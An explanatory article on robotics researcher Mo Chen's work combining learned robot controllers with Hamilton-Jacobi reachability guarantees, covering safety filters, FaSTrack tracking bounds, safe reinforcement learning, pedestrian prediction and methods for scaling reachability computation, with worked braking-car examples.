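# Mo Chen's work on combining robot learning with reachability-based safety guarantees

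## What does Mo Chen argue for, and what does reachability analysis prove?

Mo Chen is a robotics researcher at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in Burnaby, Canada, where he directs the Multi-Agent Robotic Systems (MARS) Lab. He works on robots that learn from data but can still be proven able to avoid failure. The proofs use Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a method that takes a model of a system and computes the states from which the system can avoid failure even under the worst disturbance the model allows. According to the MARS Lab, Chen studied engineering physics at the University of British Columbia, finished a doctorate at Berkeley with Claire Tomlin in 2017, and then spent a year as a postdoc at Stanford with Marco Pavone. He joined SFU in the fall of 2018, according to *Mo Chen*, a profile on the site of Pavone's Autonomous Systems Lab. Since 2020 he has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair,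 which provides long-term research funding through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). The chair was renewed in 2025, according to CIFAR's *Mo Chen*.

### The case for a hybrid

Chen's Berkeley thesis, *High Dimensional Reachability Analysis*, is mainly about making reachability analysis computationally practical for larger systems. But it already explores combining the method's formal guarantees with machine learning and with the fast motion planners that roboticists commonly use.

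Chen has publicly given several reasons for the combination. In Simon Fraser University's *AI researcher Mo Chen works to integrate useful and safe robots* (January 2021), he said theory helps in designing algorithms with guaranteed safety and in making learning algorithms more efficient. His group builds prior knowledge about robots and their surroundings into deep learning so that the robots learn their tasks faster, he said. He also said the lab tests its theory in simulation first, then often finds that the real world behaves differently and has to refine what it built.

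A few weeks later, he told SFU's student newspaper that the use of robots is "still limited by the lack of safety", and that research has to find the "fine balance between being safe enough and being too safe" (Aviles, 2021, *SFU professor Dr. Mo Chen appointed as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair*). He also wanted robots to consider how people will react to their actions when choosing what to do, rather than only respond to what they sense. He took no side on trust, and asked only that both believers and sceptics inform themselves.

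By 2025, Chen was calling his approach "hybrid AI". In a talk that year at a conference of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is a fellow, he asked why robots are still largely absent from hospitals and restaurants when the hardware is so advanced. Amii's *Mo Chen, Hybrid AI for Seamless Human-Robot Co-Navigation* (2025) summarises his answer, which is to combine the data efficiency and interpretability of planning and control theory with the intuition and scalability of deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward). In a live podcast at the same event, Amii's *Approximately Correct Live* (2025), he explained that hand-written rules are not enough on their own. Roads have explicit traffic rules, but in corridors and lobbies people rely on habits that they follow easily and would struggle to write down. He added that a robot needs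 to recognise when it is in an unfamiliar situation.

Chen was already making this case in early 2021, when the abstract of a talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2021* (2021) described hybrid approaches as increasingly important. The same sentence appears in the abstract for *Waterloo. AI Seminar* (2023), where the promised benefit is reinforcement learning that is easier to interpret.

Of these reasons, guaranteed safety and the demand that a robot recognize situations it can't handle are directly about safety. Faster learning, data efficiency and scalability concern resources and performance, and would be just as good reasons for a robot that could not hurt anyone. Interpretability is partly about safety, because an engineer who can read a controller has a better chance of spotting its faults, but reading a controller proves nothing about it. The "fine balance" remark is mostly about usefulness,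 since a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. Someone could therefore accept the whole efficiency argument for hybrid AI and still have no guarantee, because any guarantee has to come from the reachability analysis.

### A game against the worst case

HJ reachability starts from a model of how a system's state changes. The *state*, $s$, is a short list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as position and speed. The *control*, $u$, is what the robot chooses, such as steering, braking or thrust. The *disturbance*, $d$, is any bounded input that the robot does not choose. Wind is the standard example, but $d$ can also represent model errors or another vehicle's moves. A function $f(s,u,d)$ gives the state's rate of change.

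The engineer then defines a *failure set*, such as all states in which the robot touches an obstacle, and a function $l(s)$ that measures a state's distance to this set. The function is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside it.

The method then sets up a game in which the controller acts to keep the system as far from failure as possible and the disturbance acts to push it into failure. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) scores each run by the smallest value of $l$ along the way, so a single moment of contact marks the run as a failure even if the system moves clear afterwards. The rules slightly favour the disturbance, which can react to the control applied up to the present instant but not to later choices. This advantage is deliberate, because a controller that can win against such a disturbance can also win against ordinary wind.

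The *value function*, $V(s,t)$, is the score that results when both sides play as well as possible from state $s$ at time $t$ until the end of a chosen horizon $T$. The states with $V \le 0$ form the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which the disturbance can force the system into the failure set at some time within the horizon, whatever the controller does. (Sign conventions vary between papers. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, counts zero as safe.) Outside the tube, $V$ is positive and the controller has a *worst-case guarantee*, a proof that it can avoid failure throughout the horizon under every disturbance within the stated bounds, provided the model is correct.

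One equation determines $V$:

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f(s,u,d),\ \ l(s) - V(s,t)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(s,T) = l(s)$$

The term $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which the value changes with time at a fixed state. The gradient $\nabla V$ gives the rate at which $V$ changes with each state variable, and its product with $f$ is the rate at which the system's motion changes the value. The controller picks $u$ to maximize that rate, and the disturbance $d$ is assumed to minimize it.

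The outer minimum covers two cases. If the closest approach to failure still lies ahead, the first term is zero, and the value stays constant along the path under best play from both sides. If the system is at its closest approach now, the second term is zero, and the value is the present distance $l(s)$. The condition on the right sets the value equal to the present distance when no time remains. A solver starts from there and works backwards in time, usually on a grid of states, where the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

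The solution also yields the safe action, at almost no extra effort:

$$u^*(s,t) = \arg\max_{u}\min_{d}\ \nabla V \cdot f(s,u,d)$$

The robot looks up which direction in the state space raises the value fastest and picks the control that moves it furthest that way against the worst disturbance. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) states the classical result that the system stays safe if it starts outside the tube and applies this control at the tube's boundary. Anywhere else, the robot can use whatever control its task requires, which makes the method attractive as a guard over a learned controller.

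The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), which Chen co-wrote, lists among the method's advantages that it handles general nonlinear dynamics and treats bounded disturbances formally. Paudel and Borquez add that it finds the largest possible safe set without anyone first having to guess a safety certificate by hand.

### A car and a wall

For example, suppose a car is $x$ metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed $v$. Its brakes can slow it by up to 5 m/s², and a disturbance, such as a downhill gradient of about 10 percent, can reduce this deceleration by up to 1 m/s². Failure means reaching the wall, so $l$ is the distance $x$.

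The best the controller can do is brake fully, and the worst the disturbance can do is remove the full 1 m/s². The car then slows at 4 m/s² and needs $v^2/(2\times 4)$ metres to stop. Over any horizon long enough for the car to come to rest, the value function is therefore

$$V = x - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

which is the gap that remains when the car has stopped. At 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 m. Without the disturbance it would slow at 5 m/s² and need only 10 m. So a car 11 m from the wall is safe in the undisturbed model, with a metre to spare, and unsafe in the disturbed one, where its value is −1.5.

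The guarantee also holds only for the time horizon used to compute the tube. Under the worst disturbance, the car at 11 m hits the wall after about 1.6 seconds, so a tube computed for one second would leave that state out. An engineer who took "outside the tube" to mean "safe" without checking the horizon would miss this collision.

The gradient has two components: an extra metre of distance adds one metre to the value, and an extra metre per second of speed reduces it by $v/4$, or 2.5 m at 10 m/s. Distance shrinks at rate $v$ and speed falls at rate $u-d$, so at 10 m/s the value changes at a rate of $-10 + 2.5\,(u-d)$ metres per second. The controller maximises this rate by braking with the full 5, and the disturbance minimises it by taking away 1. The resulting rate is zero, so the margin holds steady, as the equation requires. If the driver brakes at only 3 and the disturbance still takes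 away 1, the margin shrinks at 5 metres per second. This is safe for the moment if the margin is 20 metres, but at the boundary, where no margin remains, it leads to a collision.

A state inside the tube is "unsafe" only in the sense that the car can't be guaranteed to stop in time. With full braking, the car at 11 m still stops in time if the disturbance stays below about 0.45 m/s², as it would on a flat road. The extra 2.5 m of distance is unnecessary there, which is a small example of Chen's "too safe" problem. The problem is worse around people. A worst-case analysis that models a pedestrian as the disturbance treats the person as trying to collide with the robot, whereas Chen wants robots to anticipate how people will actually react. Better predictions would let a robot keep smaller distances, but its safety would then depend on the predictions being right.

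### What every such proof assumes

The guarantee depends first on a correct model. Suppose rain cuts the car's brakes from 5 m/s² to 3. With the same disturbance, the car now slows at only 2 m/s² and needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. At 13 m from the wall, the old value function still gives +0.5, but the car hits the wall at nearly 7 m/s. The mathematics is correct for a car with better brakes. Chen's remark about simulation and reality matters here because each difference his group finds on a real robot may also be a difference between that robot and the system in the proof.

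The disturbance bounds must also be correct. If the disturbance can reduce braking by 2 m/s² where the engineer allowed for 1, the stopping distance rises from 12.5 m to 16.7 m. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) also uses the disturbance to represent uncertainty about the model itself. An engineer can cover the rain and the hill together by allowing for a loss of 3 m/s², but still has to know that 3 is enough. The car must then keep 25 m from the wall at 10 m/s, even on dry, level roads.

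The third assumption is that the robot knows its own state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) calls the state that reachability traditionally relies on "privileged". Real robots seldom have access to it and instead estimate their state from noisy sensors. If a car 13 m from the wall is doing 10.5 m/s but its speedometer reads 10 m/s, the value appears to be +0.5 when it is really about −0.8.

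Paudel and Borquez measured how much estimation error can matter. They simulated a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, aimed it through an obstacle, and let a standard reachability controller take over whenever the *estimated* state came too close to the tube. The car still collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs, compared with 93.4% without protection. The simulation had no adversarial disturbance, so estimation error alone caused the collisions. In a second test, with a simulated quadrotor in worst-case wind, the standard method collided in 70.8% of runs. The starting position errors there were typically around 15 cm on each axis, and the obstacle had a radius of half a metre. The failure is not a corner case, although both tests were harsh because the nominal controller steered at the obstacle.

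Paudel and Borquez's remedy is to make the robot's uncertainty part of the state and let the adversary choose unexpected sensor readings, within bounds. At the more cautious of two settings, the quadrotor had no collisions in 2,000 runs. A large fixed safety margin also prevented every collision, but it kept the quadrotor an average of 0.79 m from the obstacle, compared with 0.49 m for the new method. The new method's guarantee is probabilistic. At the more cautious setting, the theorem gives at least a 98.9% chance, at any single instant, that the robot is not in collision, and only if the estimation errors follow a Gaussian distribution whose spread the estimator reports correctly. Paudel and Borquez do not prove a bound for a whole run.

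If the value function's margin shrinks while the car brakes as hard as it can, an assumption has failed, because this cannot happen when the model, the bounds and the state are all correct. On the wet road, the margin shrinks at once, by 5 metres per second when the car is travelling at 10 m/s, so a half-metre margin is gone in about a tenth of a second. By then the driver is already braking fully and has nothing better to try. To detect unknown situations, as Chen asks, a robot would need an earlier warning.

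## How can a robot be kept safe when its planner or policy has not been verified?

The usual answer is a *safety filter*, a component that lets another controller run the robot while the value function is positive and overrides it when the value is about to reach zero. The other controller, called the *policy*, does not have to be verified. It is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action.

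Suppose the braking car from before, with $V = x - v^2/8$, runs a policy that has not learned about walls and always commands a speed of 10 m/s. At 40 m from the wall, the value is 27.5 m, and the filter leaves the policy's commands unchanged. The value then falls by 10 m every second. After 2.75 seconds, the car is 12.5 m from the wall, the value is zero, and the filter replaces the policy's command with full braking.

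The value changes continuously, so it cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. At zero the filter brakes fully, which holds the value steady under the worst disturbance and raises it under any weaker one. The value therefore never becomes negative, and the car stops at the wall in the worst case and short of it otherwise. A filter that switches slightly above zero keeps the car from touching the wall at all. This holds for any policy, whether it is a neural network, a hand-written script or a random number generator, because the filter overrides it at the boundary.

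The proof assumes that the filter acts instantly, but real controllers work in time steps. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second and the policy accelerates at 3 m/s², with the slope adding another 1 m/s². The value falls by about 2 m between checks, so this filter has to take over with a margin of 2 m.

### Planning with one model and driving another

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves and has to replan in a fraction of a second, which is far too little time to solve a new reachability problem every time the map changes. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by leaving obstacles out of the reachability computation.

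One approach uses two models of the same robot. The *planning model* is simple enough for a planner to search in real time, and leaves out wind. The *tracking model* has more state variables and includes wind. The planner moves a simulated robot through the map using the planning model, and the real robot follows it. The engineer needs to know in advance how far apart the two robots can get.

To find out, Herbert and colleagues set up a pursuit game. The real robot is the pursuer. The planned point is the evader, and the game assumes that it moves in the worst possible way, with the wind on its side. Only the relative state $r$ matters, meaning the robot's position relative to the plan together with the robot's remaining state variables, such as its speed. If $l(r)$ measures the tracking error, the value function is

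$$V(r,T) = \sup_{\gamma_p,\gamma_d}\ \inf_{u}\ \max_{0\le t\le T}\ l(r(t))$$

where $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_d$ are the rules by which the plan and the wind respond to the robot's control $u$. The sign convention is the reverse of the car's: a large value is bad here, and the controller minimises it. The value is the largest error that can ever open up from a given starting point. The smallest value anywhere, $\underline{V}$, is the best the robot can promise, and the states with $V \le \underline{V}$ give the *tracking error bound*, the largest distance that can open between the plan and the robot.

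When the robot runs, it enlarges every obstacle it senses by this bound, and the planner looks for a path that avoids the enlarged obstacles. A hybrid controller then follows the path. When the robot is well inside the bound, the controller can use any tracking method, such as one that saves fuel. When the robot is near the edge, the controller must use the optimal control from the game, which it looks up in a stored table. This works like the earlier safety filter, except that it uses the robot's distance from the plan instead of its distance from the wall.

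The game allows for a planner designed to make its robot lose the path, though no real planner is designed this way. The bound therefore holds for every path the planning model can follow, so the engineer can change planners without recomputing anything.

In *FaSTrack*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) extended the method and tested it in three simulations. In the first, a car with five state variables followed a plan made for a simpler, constant-speed car with three. Computing the bound on tracking error took 23 hours on a grid of about 55 million points and gave 0.065 in the simulation's units of length. While the car drove, planning took about 66 milliseconds per step and finding the tracking control took about 2 milliseconds. The observed error stayed below 0.05, but the disturbances were random, so this run did not test the worst case.

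In the second simulation, a quadrotor with ten state variables followed a point that could move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, while simulated wind acted in the worst way its limits allowed. The computation took about 12 hours and was feasible only because the quadrotor's equations split into smaller subsystems. The tracking error stayed within the bound of about 0.9 m. The planner has to leave that margin on each side, so it treats any gap narrower than about 1.8 m as closed, even one the quadrotor could easily fit through.

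For the third pair of models, the value never converged because the plan could keep getting further ahead, so Chen and colleagues used a bound that grows with time. The bound was never smaller than 1.11 m, and the observed error stayed below 0.45 m. Letting the bound grow, rather than using its largest size throughout, shortened the flight from 14.6 to 13.4 seconds.

All three results come from simulations with static obstacles, although Chen and colleagues cite hardware demonstrations in other papers, including one among pedestrians. The guarantee assumes perfect sensing and a correct tracking model. The robot must also detect obstacles from at least the bound plus the distance the planner can cover in one step. This minimum distance assumes a planning model that can stop instantly.

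The 2017 paper lists neural networks among the planners that fit the framework, but none of the three planners in the 2021 tests was learned. They were a grid-based method, a random tree search and an optimiser, all of which take the enlarged obstacles as an input and search for a way around them. A neural network trained on examples can output a path through an obstacle, which the robot would then follow into the obstacle. It can also output a path on which the quadrotor's planning model moves at 0.6 m/s when the bound assumes at most 0.5, and then the bound no longer applies. So a learned planner needs a checker that rejects such paths, and the robot needs a safe fallback for when the checker rejects every path. Both are much easier to build than a proof that the network never outputs such paths.

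### Learning behind a filter

An untrained reinforcement learning agent tries many bad actions. The filter's proof covers any policy, including a half-trained one, so an engineer can put the filter between the agent and the robot from the start of training. This is one way to get *safe exploration*, which means trying new actions without entering failure states.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* was published in 2019 by Jaime Fisac, Claire Tomlin and others. Chen was not a co-author, though he worked with Fisac and Tomlin on FaSTrack. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) group the framework with methods that typically keep training safe by relying on strong assumptions, such as known or stable dynamics or an existing safe controller. A related method by Akametalu, one of Fisac's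 co-authors, and colleagues treats the unknown part of the dynamics as a disturbance and learns it from data, so the safety filter can become less cautious. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic, because the learned limits may be wrong. Chen's group has used reachability to supply training data and rewards, which influences what a policy learns but does not by itself block a dangerous action.

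Eisele and colleagues start with only a definition of failure and a set of recorded data. Their method learns a model of the robot that also estimates where its own predictions are unreliable. It then trains a filter inside that model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. The agent explores with the filter active and collects data that improves the model, so the next filter can be less restrictive. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method had at most one failure per training run. On that task and on a simulated walking robot, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. However, the protection depends on the accuracy of the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that a region is safe and rates that prediction as reliable, the filter will let the agent go there.

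### What a filter costs

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that preventing an agent from trying dangerous things need not make it learn less. They call a filter *perfect* if it always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if the robot is certain to remain in the largest set of states within which it can avoid failure forever.

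With a perfect filter, the best score any policy can earn equals that of the best policy that never risks failure. The filter never changes that safe policy's actions, so the policy earns the same score with the filter as without it, and the best filtered score is at least that high. It cannot be higher, because the robot performs only safe actions, whatever a policy proposes. A learning algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment also converges behind the filter, and so ends up with the best safe policy.

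The theorem holds only if the filter is perfect, training starts from safe states, the environment doesn't change over time, and the same filter stays on after training. It covers only the end of learning and gives no limit on how long that takes. It also compares results only with the best *safe* policy, so an unfiltered agent may still score higher if cutting a corner past an obstacle earns a high reward.

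Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a simulated wheeled robot. They could not compute a perfect filter for a robot with more than 40 observed variables, so they learned an approximate value function and a fallback policy. One filter used the learned value directly and allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. The other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the robot could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. With both filters, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

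*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety filter with a method that learns the task and safety together. The filter earned less reward in 10 of 11 simulated tasks, often by a wide margin. With a hopping robot, it earned 1,170 and the joint method earned 3,267. Fisac co-authored both this paper and the optimality proof. The results do not contradict the proof, which applies only to a perfect filter, because these tasks are too large for an exact value function and the filter was therefore imperfect.

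On real hardware, a learned safety filter can reduce failures with only a small loss in task performance. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to turn objects such as a knife and a wineglass to requested positions. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter cut the number of drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. The operator can adjust how strongly the filter corrects the policy to balance preventing drops against reaching goals. The filter reduces drops but comes with no proof that it will prevent them.

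Eisele and colleagues also found that an otherwise similar method without a filter consistently earned more reward. Their filter keeps the agent out of places that may be safe but where the model's predictions are still uncertain, whereas a perfect filter would let the agent in if they were safe. The theorem is probably best read as showing that a filter hurts final performance when it blocks safe actions, which approximate filters do.

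### People

Treating a pedestrian as the worst-case disturbance leaves a robot very little space. At a typical walking speed of 1.42 m/s, a person could reach any point within about 4.3 m in three seconds, a circle of 57 square metres. The room where Chen's group recently tested a robot among walking people measures 9.6 by 5.4 m, or 52 square metres. If one person stood in the middle of that room, a planner that avoided everywhere they could reach in three seconds would have almost no space left for the robot.

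Abrupt interventions are a second problem. Suppose the car with the wall-blind policy is on a flat road, where the brakes work better than in the worst case. As soon as the filter brakes, the value rises above zero, so the policy regains control and drives on until the filter has to brake again. The car stops safely, but its brakes switch on and off all the way to the wall, which engineers call chattering. According to Oh and colleagues, several earlier studies reported this when the policy did not take the filter into account. One is *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human–Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), which Chen wrote with Karen Leung and others.

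Chen's group has since worked on predicting what people will probably do. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, assume that a person is walking to one of several possible goals, and chooses movement $u$ at position $z$ with probability

$$\pi(u \mid z;\beta,g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(z,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(z,u';g)}}$$

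Here $Q$ scores how well the movement serves goal $g$, and $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient*. Suppose walking towards a shelf scores 2 points more than turning away. With $\beta = 1.5$, the model makes walking towards the shelf about 20 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two are nearly equally likely. After each observed step, the robot updates its estimates of the goal and $\beta$. If someone moves in a way that fits none of the goals, the robot gives more weight to low values of $\beta$, and its predictions spread out. The robot thus becomes less confident when its model predicts the person poorly, which partly meets Chen's demand that robots recognise unfamiliar situations.

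The program makes a forecast by simulating 8,192 copies of the person, called particles. It gives each a goal and a $\beta$ drawn from the current estimate, and moves them all forward together on a graphics processor (GPU). The share of particles that land in each part of the room gives the probability of finding the person there. For one person and ten time steps, this takes 8 milliseconds, or about 125 forecasts a second. Lu and colleagues report a 300-fold speed-up over plain Python code on an ordinary processor. By their timings, the program is about 29 times as fast as compiled code on that same processor. In the room, the robot moved among up to five people, and the program made 11 forecasts a second when all five were present.

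The planner adds a penalty of 1,000 to any step at which the estimated probability of a collision is 0.1 or more. Otherwise it penalizes only time. Penalizing estimated risk is quite different from guaranteeing safety in the worst case. A step with a 9% risk adds no collision penalty, and six such steps with independent risks would give a 43% overall chance of a collision. The planner can also choose a path that incurs the penalty, and if it finds no collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot keeps following the old one. Above all, the probabilities come from a model of people that may be wrong. A reachability proof requires the engineer to bound how a person can move, but not to guess what the person wants.

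In the experiments, the robot was at first "too safe" because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues therefore made the model treat fast movement as practically impossible for anyone standing still. This freed up space, but the forecast no longer covered a person who suddenly sets off at speed. They also saw near-misses between the robot and people, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatched models, and they suggest adding a method like FaSTrack. Such a method would limit how far the robot strays from its own plan, but it would not help if the robot had misjudged where a person was going.

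A second paper from the group that month, *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Bui and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker evidence on safety. The researchers trained a neural network on recorded pedestrian paths to propose whole trajectories in a single pass, which a conventional controller then refines. Safety affects only the weights on the training examples and a penalty in the controller, so the robot can still take an unsafe path. In 500 simulated scenes, the robot came within half a metre of a pedestrian, which counted as a collision, in 4.6% of scenes with the combined method and 10% with the conventional controller alone. The simulated pedestrians followed recorded paths and could not step aside, so these rates may overstate the danger. The researchers also ran the planner on a real robot among one to four people, replanning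 up to 50 times a second, but they report no collision rate for that trial.

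## What happens to the guarantee when a system is too large to compute exactly?

The braking car has two state variables and a one-line formula for its value function. Most robots have no such formula, so a solver lays a grid over the states and computes the value at every grid point, one small time step after another. With 100 points per dimension, two state variables need 10,000 points, three need a million and six need a trillion. At four bytes per number, the six-variable value function takes up 4 terabytes at a single time step. Engineers call this exponential growth in grid points the *curse of dimensionality*.

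A coarser grid takes less memory but captures less detail. With 25 points per dimension, six variables need 244 million points, or about 1 GB for each moment in time, so a controller that needs the values at 100 moments needs about 100 GB. At that resolution, a position axis 10 m long has only one point every 42 cm. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points along every axis and also halves the longest time step the solver can safely take, so in six dimensions the computation grows 128-fold.

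Six variables is not many, since three cars that can each move and turn already have nine. Chen and others have tried splitting the system into smaller ones, computing the full grid faster, and replacing the grid with a neural network. Splitting and faster computation can preserve the worst-case guarantee, but a trained network has no guarantee until someone checks it.

### Splitting the system

Suppose a car drives at constant speed $v$ and can only steer. Its position $(p_x, p_y)$ and heading $\theta$ change according to

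$$\dot p_x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = u$$

Neither position coordinate appears in the other's equation, so the car splits into two subsystems, $(p_x,\theta)$ and $(p_y,\theta)$, which share the heading and the steering. A solver can handle each on a two-dimensional grid. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) showed when the two results can be combined without error.

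In the example, the car hits a square obstacle only if $p_x$ and $p_y$ are both within 0.5 of the centre at the same moment. To avoid it, the car needs a steering plan that keeps one coordinate out of that range, while the other can take any value. The car is therefore in danger only if it is in danger in both subsystems, and the overlap of the two unsafe sets is exactly the set that a three-dimensional computation would find. With 251 points per dimension, the direct computation took about 80 minutes and the split one about 30 seconds, and the plotted results were indistinguishable.

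If the car instead had to avoid two walls, one in each direction, it would need a single steering plan that deals with both. Each subsystem may call for a different plan, and the car has only one steering wheel. Without disturbances, the results for a single moment in time are:

| Task | Subsystems share a control | Separate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a set defined by both conditions together (a square) | exact | exact |
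| Avoid two sets at once (two walls) | can fail | exact |
| Reach either of two goals | exact | exact |
| Reach a goal defined by both conditions together | can fail | exact |

A safety filter must determine whether the car can fail at *any* moment within the horizon. A car might pass through the obstacle's range of $p_x$ after 0.1 seconds and its range of $p_y$ after 0.4 seconds without ever touching the square. Chen and colleagues therefore recombine the sets at each moment before merging them over time. They prove that the result is exact provided the unsafe set is non-empty at every moment in the horizon. If it is empty at any moment, the merged set may leave out unsafe states, so an engineer has to check this condition before trusting the result.

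The method becomes slightly conservative when the same disturbance, such as a gust, acts on both subsystems. Each computation assumes the gust that is worst for its own subsystem, but a single gust may not be the worst for both. The recombined unsafe set can therefore be too large but never too small, so every state outside it is still safe. If a separate disturbance acts on each subsystem, the sets for a single moment stay exact. This is true of the ten-variable quadrotor, which splits into subsystems of four, four and two variables, each with its own wind. At 100 points per dimension, the split reduces the grid from $10^{20}$ points to about 200 million, which is why FaSTrack could handle this quadrotor.

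Many models can't be split this cleanly. In the six-variable "bicycle" model, a common approximation of a four-wheeled car, the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate all affect one another. *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition* (Li and Chen, 2019) still splits this model into six overlapping subsystems of two or three variables each. When a subsystem depends on a variable it doesn't include, the method treats that variable as an extra disturbance that can jump to its worst value at any instant.

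Treating the missing variable as a completely free disturbance would make far too many states look unsafe. Li and Chen limit it to values inside another subsystem's unsafe set, which the program computes at the same time. Other values don't matter because a state counts as unsafe in the final result only if it is unsafe in every subsystem.

Li and Chen prove that the approximate value never exceeds the true one, so the method can label a safe state unsafe but not the reverse. On a four-variable test system, it took 2.5 seconds instead of 420, and the unsafe set was only a little larger than the exact one. The bicycle model took 17 minutes for a two-second horizon. Li and Chen had no exact solution to compare this with, so it is unknown how much of the safe space the method labels unsafe there.

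### Leaking corners

The "can fail" entries in the table are dangerous because the method can guarantee a result that the full system cannot achieve. Suppose a point can move at up to 1 m/s in any direction and has 0.2 seconds to get from (1.2, 1.2) into a square that extends from −1 to 1 on both axes. It needs to cover 0.2 m along each axis, so it arrives just in time in each subsystem. But the real point arrives too late, because the nearest corner is 0.28 m away diagonally and it cannot move at 1 m/s along both axes at once, as the subsystem calculations allow.

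Researchers call such states *leaking corners*. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, a paper from Chen's group by He, Mariappan and colleagues, presented in December 2025, defines them as the states where the recombined value differs from the true one and gives a way to repair them. Leaking corners occur where the two subsystems' values are close together, because neither subsystem can give up any control there without changing the answer. The program compares the two values to find these places, recomputes the values there with the full equation, and then moves on to neighbouring points until the values stop changing.

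In the moving-point example, 1,344 of the 10,201 grid points had wrong values after ten time steps. The comparison found only 1,001 of them, but the spreading updates corrected the rest. In a six-variable test with a quadrotor, about 3.9 million points were wrong after a single 0.02-second step, and none were after the repair.

The repair is slow, however. For a horizon of 0.1 seconds, the quadrotor computation took 263 seconds, of which the repair took 251. At that rate, a one-second horizon would take about 44 minutes. Chen and his colleagues had not yet made the repair run in parallel, so it could be faster. Their theory also doesn't cover systems with disturbances, such as wind.

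An engineer can also check for leaking corners and avoid plans that have them. Jiang, Arfvidsson, Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 for robots with complex tasks. Their method builds a tree of reachable sets for the task and checks whether each approximation errs in a safe direction.

### Computing the full grid faster

Faster software solves the same equation, so it needs no new theorem. Chen's group released one such program, *OptimizedDP*, described by Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022). Older MATLAB software stored every intermediate quantity for the entire grid. OptimizedDP instead computes each point's new value in one go, processes the points in the order they are stored in memory, and spreads the work over all the processor's threads.

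On a 16-thread desktop processor, a four-variable problem with 60 points per dimension took 19 seconds, compared with 196 seconds in MATLAB. A six-variable problem with 25 points per dimension took 24 hours, and the MATLAB software could not run it. That problem was to compute the tracking error bound of an underwater vehicle, the kind of bound FaSTrack uses. In 2021, the group also moved reachability computations onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with circuits that can be configured for one algorithm.

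Bui and colleagues regard six dimensions as the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. By the 128-fold rule, computing the underwater vehicle with 50 points per dimension instead of 25 would take about 128 days. One copy of the value function alone would need 62 GB, almost twice the computer's memory.

An "exact" solution also contains numerical error from the grid. OptimizedDP and the MATLAB software agreed to within about 0.00001 with a simple first-order method, but with a second-order method their values for the four-variable problem differed by as much as 0.25. Both were meant to solve the same equation, so at least one was off by 0.125 or more somewhere. A safety filter that uses such a value function should therefore switch to the safety controller while the value is still slightly above zero, even when the model is perfect.

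### Replacing the grid with a network

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and outputs a value, $V_\theta(s,t)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the network's adjustable weights. The network's size depends on how complicated the value function is, not directly on the number of state variables. Chen was not an author, though he had worked with both Bansal and Tomlin on decomposition.

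Nobody has correct values to train such a network on, since computing them is the original problem. DeepReach uses the equation itself instead. It samples random states and times and adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\big|V_\theta(s,T) - l(s)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\Big|\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t} + \max_u\min_d \nabla V_\theta\cdot f,\ \ l(s) - V_\theta\Big\}\Big|$$

The first term applies only at the final time, where the correct value is the distance to failure. The second is the *residual*, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation from the first section, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the first term, the network could learn a useless constant function that also solves the equation. Training starts at the final time and gradually works backwards, as a grid solver does.

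The network uses sine waves because the safe action depends on the value's gradient. The more common ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, so their gradient jumps from one piece to the next. In 2020, Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-variable problem in which several vehicles avoid each other, and on a ten-variable problem in a narrow passage. Both problems had far too many variables for the grid methods of the time.

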